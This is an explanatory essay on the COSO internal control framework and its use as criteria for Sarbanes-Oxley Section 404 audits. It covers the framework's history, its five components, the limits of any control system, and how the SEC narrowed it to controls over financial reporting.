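# The COSO Internal Control Framework as Criteria for Auditing Controls

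## Why an audit of controls needs criteria, and where COSO came from

Internal control is the process by which a company's board, management and staff seek reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the company will meet its objectives. Much of it is routine, such as matching each supplier's invoice to a delivery note before paying it, having a second person approve large payments, and having someone outside the cash office compare the company's records with the bank's every month. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body, published a general description of this process, the Internal Control–Integrated Framework, in 1992 and updated it in 2013. Nearly all US public companies judge their own controls against it. Companies need such a framework because Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed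 in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, requires managers to report each year whether their controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, the outside auditor must report on the same question.

An audit of controls needs criteria, the benchmarks against which the auditor measures those controls. COSO's criteria are general because they have to fit a bank, a mine and a software firm, and critics have long doubted that two auditors applying such general criteria would reach the same conclusion. People who want independent audits of how AI developers manage the dangers of their models now face a similar difficulty.

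### Auditing a number and auditing a process

An auditor can check the inventory figure in a balance sheet against accounting rules. Suppose a company reports $12 million of inventory. The rules generally require it to value the goods at the lower of their cost and their expected selling price less the cost of selling. The auditor counts a sample of the goods, looks up what the company paid, checks recent selling prices and calculates her own figure. If she gets $11 million, the company has overstated its inventory by $1 million and can correct the error with one entry. She has to use judgement, for instance about how much of the slow-moving stock will ever sell, but two auditors who disagree about that are still estimating the same quantity.

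An auditor can't judge a process by checking an amount. Take a small company where one bookkeeper both adds new suppliers to the payment system and releases the payments, so she could invent a supplier and pay herself. The owner reads through the bank statement at the end of each month. One auditor may call this control ineffective because nobody should hold both powers. Another may call it effective because the owner would notice a strange payee within weeks. They agree on the facts but disagree about what the control is for (stopping theft, or keeping the accounts right), how much assurance is enough, and whether a later check can make up for a missing earlier one. Someone has to decide these points before an auditor visits the company and write the decisions down as criteria.

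An auditor cannot tell from the results alone whether a company's controls are effective. The accounts may be correct in a year when nobody checked anything, because nobody made a mistake or stole. A well-designed control may still miss a clever forgery, since it provides only reasonable assurance. The auditor therefore has to examine how the process is designed and whether people carry it out, and she needs a description of a good process to compare it with.

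### The parts of an attestation

An attestation is an independent practitioner's written conclusion on whether a subject matter meets stated criteria. In an audit of controls under Section 404, the subject matter is the company's internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the part of internal control that concerns the reliability of published financial statements. Management is the responsible party because it built the controls and answers for them. The practitioner is an accounting firm that gathers evidence and signs the report. The users, mainly investors and lenders, rely on the report because they cannot inspect the company themselves.

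The criteria are the fifth part, and the other four depend on them. Management assesses its controls against the criteria, the practitioner tests the controls against the same criteria, and the user must know which criteria were used to understand the result. Without criteria, the report would be only a statement that an accounting firm had looked at the controls and approved of them. An investor could not tell whether the firm had looked for safeguards against theft or only for arithmetical checks. Management could not dispute an adverse finding, and a second firm could not repeat the work.

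If management wrote its own criteria, it could write down what the company already does and pass. This is one reason to use a published framework from an outside body and to disclose which one. The Section 404 rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003), require management's annual report to identify the framework used. The framework must also be suitable, which means it is unbiased, allows reasonably consistent measurement, includes anything that would change the conclusion, and is relevant to the subject.

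### What Section 404 requires, and of whom

Under Section 404(a), management must state that it is responsible for adequate controls over financial reporting and must assess whether they were effective at the end of the fiscal year. Under 404(b), the accounting firm that audits the company's financial statements must attest to that assessment, and it may not do so as a separate engagement. Because the assessment concerns a single date, a company that finds a flaw in its controls in June and repairs it can still report effective controls in December, if the repair has held. In *Internal Control Reporting*, Ramos and Durak (2004) explained to accountants preparing for the first reports that a single material weakness, meaning a serious deficiency in controls, bars management from calling its controls effective. Management must also disclose the weakness.

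Many companies are exempt from Section 404(b), the auditor's part of Section 404. The SEC repeatedly postponed Section 404 for the smallest companies between 2003 and 2009, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies from 404(b) if their public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, is below $75 million. In 2012 Congress also exempted "emerging growth companies", a status that lasts for up to five years after a company first sells shares to the public and ends sooner if its annual revenue reaches $1.235 billion or it grows past certain other limits. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with revenue under $100 million and a float under $700 million. By 2024, 51.9 percent of reporting companies fell outside the auditor's requirement, according to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026).

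That document, a proposal the SEC issued in May 2026, would go much further. Only companies with a float of at least $2 billion and at least five years of reporting would still need the attestation. The SEC estimates that 19.2 percent of reporting companies would meet both conditions, and that companies above the $2 billion line account for about 93.5 percent of the market's total float. *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*, an undated law-firm alert on Mondaq, reports the agency's estimate that about 1,596 companies would become exempt. The change had not taken effect by late November 2026, when A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) projected final rules in early 2027.

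The main argument for the exemption is that much of the cost of an attestation is fixed, so it weighs more on small companies than on large ones. Some commenters also cited research linking earlier exemptions for low-revenue companies to more share issuance and investment, with no detectable fall in reporting quality, although Mondaq notes that the researchers warned against extending the finding. The SEC concedes, however, that an auditor's attestation can reveal a material weakness that management missed or misclassified. In a letter to the agency, the law professor George Georgiev (2026) objected that the proposal would make non-attestation the default for about 81 percent of the companies in its analysis.

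Whatever the SEC decides, the exemption applies only to 404(b). Managers of exempt companies must still assess their controls and name a framework, but no outsider would check how they applied it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the standards for these audits and inspects the firms that perform them, was working on other matters in the autumn of 2026. Its project list, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, shows that on 2 November the SEC approved amendments to the standard on audit firms' quality control. The next day, the PCAOB proposed new rules for the letters that auditors give to underwriters, according to Legal 500's *PCAOB Proposes Update Rules Related To Auditor Comfort Letters* (2026).

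### Half a century of definitions

Accountants had their own reason to define internal control long before 2002. As companies grew, auditors stopped checking transactions one by one and began to test samples. The more an auditor could trust the company's own checks, the smaller the sample she needed. The SEC wrote this practice into its rules in 1941. Auditors were asking a narrow question, how much of a company's control system mattered to their audit of the accounts, and the definitions kept shifting as the profession tried to answer it.

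The American Institute of Accountants, the profession's national body, published an early and very broad definition of internal control in 1949. It covered the plan of organisation and all the methods a business used to safeguard its assets, check that its accounting data were accurate, promote efficiency and encourage staff to follow management's policies. An auditor of financial statements could hardly take responsibility for all of that, so later definitions divided internal control into "administrative controls" and "internal accounting controls", and only the latter concerned the auditor.

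Congress made the accounting half of internal control a legal requirement in 1977. From 1973 the Watergate investigations had exposed companies that made illegal political contributions out of corporate funds, and the SEC then found that undisclosed, questionable payments were widespread at home and abroad. In response, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act wrote into law a passage of the auditing standards that had guided auditors in planning their work. Companies with registered securities had to maintain accounting controls sufficient to give reasonable assurance that transactions had management's authorisation, that the records allowed proper financial statements and kept track of assets, that nobody had access to assets without authorisation, and that someone compared the recorded assets with the real ones at reasonable intervals.

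In 1988 the auditing profession changed its own definition of internal control again. Statement on Auditing Standards No. 55 replaced the split between accounting and administrative controls with an "internal control structure" made up of the control environment, the accounting system and control procedures. Safeguarding assets, a primary objective in the older standard, became one of several kinds of control procedure.

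Because of these differences, a director, a prosecutor and an auditor could discuss the same company's "internal control" and mean different things. Suppose a retailer's warehouse loses goods to theft every week, while its accountants count the stock monthly and write off the losses correctly. By the 1949 definition, its internal control is plainly deficient, since that definition includes protecting assets. Under the 1977 Act, the retailer meets the requirement to compare records with assets but probably fails the one on access. An auditor working from the 1988 standard might conclude that the thefts had little bearing on her audit, because the balance sheet is correct.

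### The Treadway Commission and its sponsors

The effort to agree on one meaning grew out of a study of fraud. In 1985 five private associations set up the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting to find out what leads companies to publish false accounts. People called it the Treadway Commission after its chairman, James C. Treadway Jr., a former SEC commissioner. COSO, the committee of its sponsors, consists of the same five:

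- The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), successor to the institute that wrote the 1949 definition, represents certified public accountants, including those who audit companies from outside.
- The American Accounting Association represents accounting academics.
- Financial Executives International, then the Financial Executives Institute, represents chief financial officers, controllers and other senior finance staff.
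- The Institute of Internal Auditors represents the auditors who examine an organisation's controls from within.
- The Institute of Management Accountants, then the National Association of Accountants, represents accountants who work inside businesses.

Members of these five groups prepare accounts, check them, or teach others to do so. None of the groups represents investors, the main users of an attestation.

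In 1987 the Treadway Commission recommended, among other things, that its sponsors work together to integrate the various concepts and definitions of internal control and develop a common reference point. After a long study, COSO published its framework in 1992 to give companies, auditors, legislators and regulators a common definition, and to give companies criteria for evaluating their own control systems. The definition was broad again, closer in scope to the 1949 definition than to the 1977 one. It covered operations and compliance with the law as well as financial reporting, and COSO divided the process of internal control into five components. In 1995 the AICPA wrote that definition into its auditing standards.

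Auditors can plan their work with a definition of internal control, but judging whether controls are effective requires criteria, and the SEC nearly confused the two. Its first draft of the Section 404 rules, in October 2002, did not refer to COSO. It defined internal control by pointing to the AICPA's auditing standard, which the agency regarded as the more formal and accessible version of COSO's text. Of the 25 commenters who addressed the definition, 14 opposed it. Several of these wanted the rules to refer to COSO directly, because the auditing standard covered how auditors should consider controls when planning an audit but gave management no measure for deciding whether its controls were effective. The American Bar Association's committees doubted that the rules could work without such a measure. In 2003 the SEC dropped the cross-reference, wrote its own definition of internal control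 over financial reporting, and left the measure of effectiveness to whichever suitable framework management named. Management did not have to choose COSO's, but months before the first reports were due, Ramos and Durak already expected most US companies to do so.

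## What the 1992 framework says internal control is

COSO's *Internal control, integrated framework* (1992) describes internal control as a "process", "effected by" a company's directors, managers and staff, that is meant to provide "reasonable assurance" that the company will achieve objectives of three kinds: effective and efficient operations, reliable financial reporting, and compliance with laws and regulations. Most of the rest of the work explains this definition. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand wrote the text for COSO, with guidance from an advisory council whose members came mostly from large companies such as Shell Oil and IBM. COSO kept the definition broad because most of the senior executives it consulted saw control broadly, and because readers could still focus on one part of it, such as controls over financial reporting.

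### The definition, phrase by phrase

COSO used "process" to mean a series of actions that runs through a company's ordinary work. It wanted managers to build controls into that work instead of adding them on top. For example, a payment system can release money only when a delivery record matches the invoice. A separate team that re-examines every payment a month later costs more and finds the mistake after the money has gone. Auditors, however, find it hard to separate built-in controls from the business itself.

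"Effected by" means that people carry out the process. A company with a manual of purchasing procedures may still have no control over purchasing if its buyers have never read the manual. The people include the board of directors, which oversees management and approves some transactions itself. COSO did not count outsiders such as regulators, customers and external auditors as part of the control system, though they may give a company useful information about its controls. A finance director therefore cannot defend a careless year-end process by pointing out that the auditors always find the errors.

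Because the definition refers to objectives, nobody can judge a company's controls without knowing what they are meant to achieve. COSO treated setting objectives as a management task that comes before internal control, so a company with a foolish strategy can still have effective controls. It also excluded the actions managers take in response to a risk. If a company fears losing its computers, for example, identifying that risk is part of internal control, but writing a disaster recovery plan is a management action outside it. Procedures for checking that the plan is sound and that staff have put it in place are part of internal control. The distinction is fine, but it means that an auditor of controls does not have to judge whether management's business decisions were wise.

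### Three categories of objective

A purchasing department has objectives in all three categories. COSO's examples of operations objectives are to buy goods that meet engineering specifications, to negotiate acceptable prices, and to review and re-certify the main suppliers every year. The department's financial reporting objectives concern the effect of purchases on the published accounts. COSO took these objectives from the auditing standards, which break accounts down into assertions: that the recorded items exist or occurred, that nothing is missing, that the company owns its assets and owes its debts, that the amounts are right, and that the accounts describe the items properly. If steel arrives on 30 December and the invoice follows in January, the debt belongs in December's accounts, and a control that records it there supports the assertion that nothing is missing. A compliance objective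 might be to package and label every chemical as the regulations require.

Internal control gives less assurance about operations than about financial reporting and compliance. An effective system should give management reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable and that the company obeys the law, because outsiders set those standards and meeting them depends largely on the company's own actions. It cannot give the same assurance about profits or market share, since a company may run its purchasing well and still miss its targets because of a competitor or bad weather. For operations, COSO asked only that the board and management learn in good time how far the company is moving towards its objectives.

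A control can also change category with circumstances. COSO's example is a fence around a company's stock and a gatekeeper who checks that someone has authorised each movement of goods. Normally these are operations controls. They prevent theft, but the accounts would be right without them, because staff periodically count the stock and record any losses. If management relies on running records without a count, as it may for quarterly accounts, a theft makes the accounts wrong, and both become controls over financial reporting. By this reasoning, the retailer with weekly thefts and monthly stock counts has poor operations controls but may have sound financial reporting controls. COSO reached the same conclusion about a bank whose lending officers ignore the credit files and lend on intuition, while its finance staff review the loans thoroughly and set aside the right reserves for losses.

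These borders are not always easy to find. *Why the COSO Frameworks Need Improvement*, an article from IRMI, a publisher of risk and insurance guidance, asks where data processing for doing business ends and data processing for financial reporting begins. Companies have to answer that question under Section 404.

### Five components in one purchasing department

The objectives are what a company is trying to achieve, and COSO's components are what it needs to achieve them. COSO could have divided the process differently, and one letter that COSO (1991) received on its draft referred to nine components. The final text has five, and a purchasing department needs all of them.

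The control environment is the attitude toward control of the people who run the company, and the conditions they create for everyone else. COSO included integrity, competence, the board's independence, management's operating style, and how the company assigns authority and hires and rewards staff. In purchasing, an example is a rule that buyers may not take gifts from suppliers, which managers follow themselves and enforce by disciplining buyers who break it. COSO called this component the foundation for the others. It described a defence contractor that had detailed policy manuals, extensive reconciliations and frequent government audits, but whose senior managers did not want to know about wrongdoing. They kept denying the signs of fraud even when these became strong, and the company received a significant fine and damaging publicity.

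Risk assessment means finding out what could stop the company from meeting an objective, estimating how serious and how likely each danger is, and considering how to manage it. For a factory that needs a steady supply of raw material, the dangers include goods that fail the specification, arrive late or cost too much. For the accounts, one danger is that deliveries in the last days of the year are never recorded in the ledger. A suitable control is a quarterly meeting where the heads of purchasing and accounting review new suppliers, staff and software and discuss what could now go wrong. COSO gave change special attention because a control that worked last year may fail after rapid growth or job cuts. It also accepted that a company need not plan for every possible danger, such as a meteor hitting its factory, though it might reasonably consider an air crash if the factory is near a runway.

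Control activities are policies and the procedures that put them into effect, and they are what most people think of as controls. A clerk compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note before the company pays it, and different people choose suppliers, record invoices and release the money. Where software does some of the checking, COSO distinguished application controls, which work inside one program, from general controls over the computer systems as a whole. A program that lists missing and duplicate purchase order numbers is using an application control. The clerk who follows up the list cannot tell from it whether it is complete, so she depends on general controls, such as testing the program before anyone uses it and limiting who may alter it.

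Information and communication covers the data people need for their work and the messages that tell them what the company expects. For example, the warehouse has to send its delivery notes to the accounts department before the month closes. A buyer who receives an improper offer from a supplier needs a way to report it, and a separate channel to a senior officer or the company's lawyer in case her boss is involved.

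Monitoring checks whether the control system still works as staff and conditions change. Some of it happens in the course of business, as when a supplier complains about an unpaid bill and someone who had no part in the original purchase finds out why. Internal auditors may also carry out a separate evaluation, for example by repeating the invoice check on a sample of payments once a year. Staff report the flaws they find to their superiors, and serious ones go to top management and the board.

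### The cube

COSO drew the relationship between objectives and components as a cube. The three categories of objective are its columns, the five components are its rows, and its depth represents the parts of the company, such as a subsidiary, a factory or the purchasing function. Every component applies to every category. Information about purchase prices, for example, helps buyers negotiate, goes into the accounts, and shows whether the company has paid the right import duty.

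Each part of the company therefore has fifteen cells, and a company with four divisions has sixty. COSO's example of a single cell is the control environment as it affects the operations objectives of one division. An evaluator can look at that cell alone, at a whole division or at a whole column. An audit under Section 404 has to consider all five rows of the financial reporting column.

### What counts as effective

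COSO considered control over financial reporting effective if the board and management have reasonable assurance that the company is preparing its published accounts reliably. It also required all five components of internal control to be present and functioning effectively, and held that components functioning this way provide that assurance. An auditor cannot directly measure management's assurance, so she examines the components and infers it from them. This is why COSO called the components criteria as well as parts of the process. A company's control can be effective for one category of objectives and ineffective for another, and each judgment applies only to a point in time.

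All five components must be present, but they need not be equally strong, and COSO allowed a control in one component to serve the purpose of a control that would normally belong to another. Several controls that each address part of a risk may also be enough together. COSO's advice for small companies applies to the bookkeeper who could pay an invented supplier. The owner can be the only person who signs cheques, or he can have the bank send its statements directly to him, unopened, and look through the paid cheques. On this view, the auditor who accepts the owner's monthly review has the stronger case, provided that the owner actually does the review and the bookkeeper cannot get to the statement first.

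The 1992 text gives no rule for deciding when a weak component counts as absent. COSO called the verdict "a subjective judgment", and Ramos and Durak advised managers to consider the components as an integrated whole, since strong controls in one area can offset weak ones in another. Two careful evaluators could agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about whether its risk assessment is informal or missing. In its 2013 revision, COSO wrote out seventeen principles that it said the original had reflected only implicitly.

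### Four volumes, and which of them held criteria

COSO published the work in four volumes. The *Executive Summary* is an overview for chief executives, directors, legislators and regulators. The *Framework* contains the definition, the components and the criteria. *Reporting to External Parties* is for companies that publish a report on their controls over financial reporting. Aldridge and Colbert (1994), in *Management's Report on Internal Control, and the Accountant's Response*, described this volume as guidance for managers preparing such a report. *Evaluation Tools* contains worksheets, a reference manual built around a generic business, and a set of forms filled in for a hypothetical company.

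Only the *Framework* sets criteria, and much of its text is explanation. Each chapter on a component ends with a list of issues for an evaluator to consider, such as whether staff face pressure to meet unrealistic targets. COSO warned that these lists were incomplete and that some items would not apply to every company. It described the *Evaluation Tools* as purely illustrative and not an integral part of the *Framework*. An auditor who follows COSO cannot fail a company merely because it lacks a control listed in the *Tools*. She has to judge whether the component that control belongs to is present and functioning.

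The *Tools* were nonetheless the most concrete part of the set, and a busy evaluator may find it easier to tick off a table of controls than to judge a control environment. IRMI's critic thought most people were a little hazy about what four of the five components meant, but saw a much bigger problem in the *Tools*, which gave sample controls for every major process in a typical business.

COSO later added to the 1992 framework, as the SEC recounted in 2003. A 1994 addendum dealt with companies that wanted their public reports to cover more of their controls for protecting assets, and a 1996 supplement applied the framework to financial derivatives. The AICPA's two-volume edition, *Internal control, integrated framework* (1994), has the first three parts and the addendum in one volume and the *Evaluation Tools* in the other.

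### Reasonable assurance in two senses

In an audit of controls, management and the auditor both seek reasonable assurance, but about different things. An effective control system gives management reasonable assurance about the accounts, meaning that they are very probably free of serious error. The auditor tests the system herself until she is confident, though not certain, that it is effective.

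COSO did not quantify "reasonable assurance." It acknowledged that people who accept the concept may still disagree about what it means and how to apply it, and it reported that executives worried about how regulators would interpret it in hindsight after a control had failed.

The auditor cannot be certain, chiefly because she tests samples. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every payment, and the approval is missing from 4 percent of them. If the auditor picks 25 payments at random, the chance that all 25 carry an approval is 0.96 to the 25th power, or about 36 percent. With 60 payments, the chance is still about 9 percent. She can reduce this risk with a larger sample or other evidence, such as watching the manager at work, but cannot remove it. The PCAOB's standard for these audits requires her to obtain reasonable assurance about whether any material weakness exists on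 the date of management's assessment.

### The limits of any control system

Management's assurance has limits that better auditing would not cure. COSO named five, which apply to every control system however well people design and run it. Any of them could let an error through the purchasing department:

- People make bad judgements. The controller reviews the stock of an ageing component, overlooks signs that the main customer has switched to a rival product, and decides that the stock will sell at full price. The accounts overstate its value.
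- Controls break down through simple mistakes. A clerk who is covering for a sick colleague matches an invoice to the wrong delivery note, and the company pays for goods it never received.
- Managers can override controls. The finance director tells the accounts clerk to hold December's repair and advertising invoices until January, which makes the year's profit look higher.
- People can collude. A buyer places orders with a sham supplier that she owns, and a warehouse clerk signs for goods that never arrive. The order, the delivery note and the invoice all match.
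- Controls cost money. A second check on 40,000 small invoices a year, at $2 each, would cost $80,000. If it would catch only $5,000 of errors, a sensible company will do without the check and accept the errors.

Some human failures fall outside these limits. COSO described a company whose unit heads signed a required report each month stating that they had performed certain reconciliations, which are comparisons of two records that should agree. After serious problems emerged, the company discovered that one unit head had thought the job was complete once he knew the size of the difference, and another had stopped after identifying the items that made it up. Neither had found and corrected the causes.

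At least two managers misunderstood the same control, and for a long time nobody noticed. That points to flaws in communication and monitoring, not just to the kind of mistake that no system prevents. COSO drew a similar lesson about override. It thought a strong, active board was often best placed to catch a dishonest management, so a finance director who overrides controls year after year raises doubts about the board as well as himself.

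### Can anything prove a clean opinion wrong?

Because of these limits, an effective control system can let a misstatement into the published accounts. Ramos and Durak quote COSO's admission that "even an effective internal control system can experience failure". Under the PCAOB's definition, a weakness is material only if it creates a "reasonable possibility" that a material misstatement will get past the company's controls or that they will catch it too late. A system with no such weakness may therefore still carry a remote chance of a large misstatement, and it may regularly let through small ones.

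The PCAOB's standard requires each auditor's report on controls to include a paragraph stating that internal control over financial reporting has inherent limitations and so may not prevent or detect misstatements. In the same paragraph, auditors must caution readers against projecting their conclusion into later periods, since conditions may change or staff may follow the procedures less carefully.

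A sceptic can object that this paragraph makes the opinion impossible to refute, because the auditor can say the controls worked if the accounts turn out to be right and blame an inherent limit if they turn out to be wrong. Investors would then learn nothing from the opinion.

The objection fails because the opinion is a claim about a process on a particular date, not a forecast about the accounts, and evidence about the process can contradict it. If an auditor reports that controls over payments were effective, and a PCAOB inspector finds from the same records that nobody approved the payments, the opinion had no basis, even if every payment was correct. After a misstatement, investigators can also ask which control should have caught the error, whether the company had that control, and whether anyone carried it out. The PCAOB's standard lists the correction of a material error in past accounts,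 and any fraud by senior managers, among the indicators of a material weakness. An auditor who learns that the finance director held back invoices to raise the profit cannot simply attribute it to the inherent risk of override.

Outcomes are also useful evidence when there are many of them. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 companies have effective controls and 100 have a material weakness, which auditors miss in ten cases. Suppose also that 2 percent of the effective group and 30 percent of the weak group publish seriously misstated accounts. Then 910 companies receive clean opinions, and 21 of them publish misstated accounts. Of those 21, 18 have effective controls and three have a weakness the auditor missed. An investor who sees one such failure learns little about the auditor, because the opinion was right in most of these cases. But misstatements occur at 2.3 percent of the companies with clean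 opinions and at 30 percent of the 90 companies with adverse ones. If real figures showed no such gap, the opinions would not help investors identify the companies more likely to misstate their accounts.

The sceptic still has a point about individual companies. An investor cannot inspect the records as the PCAOB can, and a single misstatement proves little. An opinion is also harder to refute when its criteria are imprecise. Anyone with access to the file can see whether a manager approved a payment. But the 1992 text leaves the adequacy of the board's oversight to judgement, so an auditor criticised on that point can reply that another reasonable auditor would have agreed with her.

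## Narrowing the objective to financial reporting

An auditor who used the whole COSO framework as criteria would have to judge whether a company buys efficiently and labels its chemicals correctly, as well as whether its accounts are reliable. In its 2003 rules, the SEC kept only the part about the accounts. It called this "internal control over financial reporting", the term most companies and auditors already used, and wrote its own definition. Management and the auditor report under Section 404 only on what falls within that definition.

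### What the definition covers

The SEC began with COSO's wording and made two changes. COSO had described internal control as a process that the board, management and other personnel carry out. One change was to add that the principal executive and financial officers must design the process or supervise its design. The same two officers must certify each quarterly and annual report under Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so they cannot treat the controls as solely the accounting department's responsibility.

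The SEC also replaced COSO's three categories of objective with a single purpose, which is to provide reasonable assurance about "the reliability of financial reporting and the preparation of financial statements for external purposes" under generally accepted accounting principles, the rules that US companies follow in their published accounts. "External purposes" includes financial statements that a company prepares for a regulator, but not figures that managers prepare for themselves, such as a weekly sales forecast.

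The SEC then listed three groups of policies and procedures that the process includes:

- Some concern records. The company must keep records that, in reasonable detail, accurately and fairly show its transactions and what it does with its assets.
- Others concern transactions. They give reasonable assurance that the company records what it needs to record to follow accounting principles, and that it receives and spends money only as management and the directors have authorised.
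- The rest concern assets. They give reasonable assurance that the company will prevent, or detect in time, any unauthorised acquisition, use or disposal of its assets that could have a material effect on the financial statements.

The clauses on records and transactions come from Section 103 of the Act, which lists what the auditor must evaluate. A few commenters had warned that leaving them out would cause confusion. By including them, the SEC made sure that management would assess the same matters as the auditor.

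"Reasonable assurance" also acquired a legal meaning that COSO had not given it. In its *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007), the SEC traced the phrase to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, where it means as much assurance as prudent officials would want when managing their own affairs. The SEC called this an objective standard but accepted that it allows a range of judgements, so prudent finance directors at similar companies could choose different controls and still comply.

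### Why the SEC stopped at financial reporting

The SEC left out COSO's operations objectives and nearly all of its compliance objectives. It kept only compliance with laws that bear directly on preparing financial statements, such as the SEC's own reporting requirements. A few commenters had asked for a much broader definition that would also cover corporate governance and enterprise risk management, the way a company handles all its risks together. The SEC agreed that these were important but rejected the broader definition for three reasons.

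The SEC put the most weight on the wording of the statute. Congress had written "internal controls" in Section 302 but "internal control structure and procedures for financial reporting" in Section 404. The SEC also pointed to cost, because many commenters had said that even the narrow definition would impose substantial burdens. Finally, it noted that independent accountants had not traditionally tested controls outside financial reporting or attested to management's assessment of them.

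The statutory argument is hard to rebut, because an agency that used a section about financial reporting to demand audits of factory safety would probably have faced a challenge in court. The argument from tradition is weaker, because Section 404 itself gave most auditors a new duty. It does have a practical basis, since training to find errors in accounts does not prepare accountants to judge whether a refinery has adequate pressure valves.

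### The fence, the thief and the 1994 addendum

Theft was the hardest case to classify. It is a loss to the business, which suggests operations, but it also makes the accounting records wrong until someone notices. In 1992 COSO listed the protection of resources among its operations objectives. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, objected within weeks. Its *Comments on Treadway Commission's Report on Internal Controls* (1992) criticized COSO for, among other things, excluding the safeguarding of assets from controls over financial reporting.

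The objection rested on the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which requires companies to have reasonable assurance that people gain access to assets only with management's authorisation. If management followed COSO and reported only on controls over the accounts, its report would not fully cover the Act's requirements. A reader could take a favourable report to mean that the company was meeting its legal duty to protect its assets, when management had not assessed whether it was.

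COSO responded in May 1994 with an addendum. It maintained that its original definition was still appropriate, but accepted that the Act covers some safeguarding controls and that some readers could reasonably expect management's reports to cover them too. It therefore defined a separate process, internal control over the safeguarding of assets, and limited it to losses that could have a material effect on the financial statements. The SEC included this definition in its definition of ICFR, as the clause on assets, because it was writing for public reports by companies already subject to the Act. The SEC thought that without the clause, people could disagree about whether ICFR included safeguarding. In 2013 COSO still kept safeguarding under operations, although some respondents had asked for a separate category.

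The SEC repeated COSO's example of a fence and gatekeeper to show where controls over financial reporting end and other controls begin. The fence and gatekeeper protect the accounts only when nobody counts the stock. Suppose a factory holds $40 million of stock, and an error of $2 million in any of its financial statements would be material, meaning large enough to matter to investors. In January the gatekeeper stops checking who takes goods out, and thieves remove $300,000 of stock a month. The factory counts its stock once a year, on 31 December. The accountants write off the $3.6 million found missing, and the annual accounts are correct.

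But the factory prepares its quarterly accounts from its running records, which overstate the stock by $0.9 million at the end of March, $1.8 million at the end of June and $2.7 million at the end of September. The September error is material, and only the gatekeeper could have prevented it, so the gate is part of ICFR at this factory. If the factory counted its stock at the end of every quarter, the gate would be an operations control again, and the thefts could continue without affecting the auditor's opinion.

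The PCAOB reached this result explicitly in *Auditing Standard No. 2*, the first standard for these audits, which it has since replaced. Its example was a company that tags its inventory to prevent theft and also counts it in time for each quarterly and annual report. If the tags fail but the count prevents a misstatement, the company has neither a material weakness nor the less severe "significant deficiency". It must still record the loss correctly and disclose it adequately.

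The SEC's clause on assets concerns losses that could have a material *effect* on the financial statements, while a material weakness concerns a material *misstatement*. Once the accountants have written off the $3.6 million theft, it has a material effect on the year's profit but causes no misstatement. The PCAOB's current standard, *AS 2201* (2007), requires the auditor to identify controls over losses that could result in a material misstatement. So the clause that brought safeguarding into ICFR adds little at a company that counts its assets in time to write off any losses.

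The SEC described its definition of internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) as consistent with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, but the Act requires controls over access to assets whether or not unauthorized access could materially affect the financial statements. A company that leaves a factory gate unwatched all year could therefore report effective ICFR and still be in breach of the Act.

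### Two yardsticks from outside COSO

The fence example gives a clear answer only because the correct stock figure and the size of error that matters are already settled, and COSO supplies neither. Accounting principles determine the correct figure, and COSO acknowledged in its later guidance that companies must look to regulators and standard setters for the rules on external reporting. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes most of these rules.

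Materiality determines how large an error must be to matter. Under the Supreme Court's test for securities cases, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Auditors convert this test into a dollar amount, often starting with 5 percent of profit before tax. For a factory that earns $40 million before tax, the auditor would start at $2 million and adjust for circumstances, since a smaller error might matter if it turned a loss into a profit. The PCAOB requires the auditor to plan the audit of controls using the same materiality considerations as the audit of the annual accounts.

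The two yardsticks let the auditor work backwards from the accounts:

1. She picks an account, such as money owed to suppliers, in which a material misstatement is reasonably possible.
2. She asks which assertion about the account could be wrong. For debts to suppliers, the main danger is usually that some are missing.
3. She follows a transaction through the company's process and looks for the points where such an error could arise.
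4. She tests the controls that address those points. She does not have to test a control whose failure could not reasonably lead to a material misstatement.

COSO's question of whether control activities are functioning is very broad. At this factory, the question becomes whether $2 million of deliveries could go missing from the ledger without anyone noticing in time. An auditor would have only the general criteria if there were no agreed idea of a correct result or a serious error, as is the case for the safety of AI models.

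The Center for Audit Quality, an advocacy body for public company auditors, points out in its *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* that some accounting figures have a range of acceptable values, such as the amount a bank sets aside for loans that customers will not repay. If a bank has lent $500 million and careful estimates of its losses run from 2.0 to 2.6 percent, or $10 million to $13 million, the auditor cannot call $11 million wrong but can reject $6 million. Controls cannot remove the judgement from such an estimate, but they can govern how the bank makes it, for example by requiring someone outside the lending department to review the assumptions.

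Some controls are also less directly linked to misstatements than others. An auditor can estimate how much a company might overpay if nobody compares invoices with delivery notes, but cannot estimate in dollars the effect of a chief executive's carelessness about ethics. The PCAOB describes controls over matters such as ethics as having an important but indirect effect on whether a company will prevent or detect a misstatement, and it still requires the auditor to evaluate the control environment.

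### Sorting the controls at a receiving dock

The same factory receives $150 million of materials a year, including drums of acid and solvent. That is $600,000 a day over 250 working days. The controls at its receiving dock serve all three of COSO's objectives, but only some of those controls matter to the auditor.

| Control at the dock | What it guards against | Inside the audit of ICFR? |
|---|---|---|
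| The clerk refuses deliveries that have no purchase order | Buying and paying for goods that nobody authorised | Yes |
| The clerk counts the drums before entering the delivery | Recording goods that never arrived | Yes |
| Accounts staff compare the last delivery notes of December with the ledger | Leaving debts out of the year's accounts | Yes |
| A guard checks goods leaving the site | Theft | Only if the company does not count its stock in time for each report |
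| A laboratory tests each batch for purity | Spoiled production | Only if the results decide the value of the stock in the accounts |
| Staff store acids away from solvents | Fire and injury | No |
| Staff label each drum as the regulations require | Breaking the law and harming workers | No |
| A manager spaces out the lorries' arrival times | Queues and wasted labour | No |

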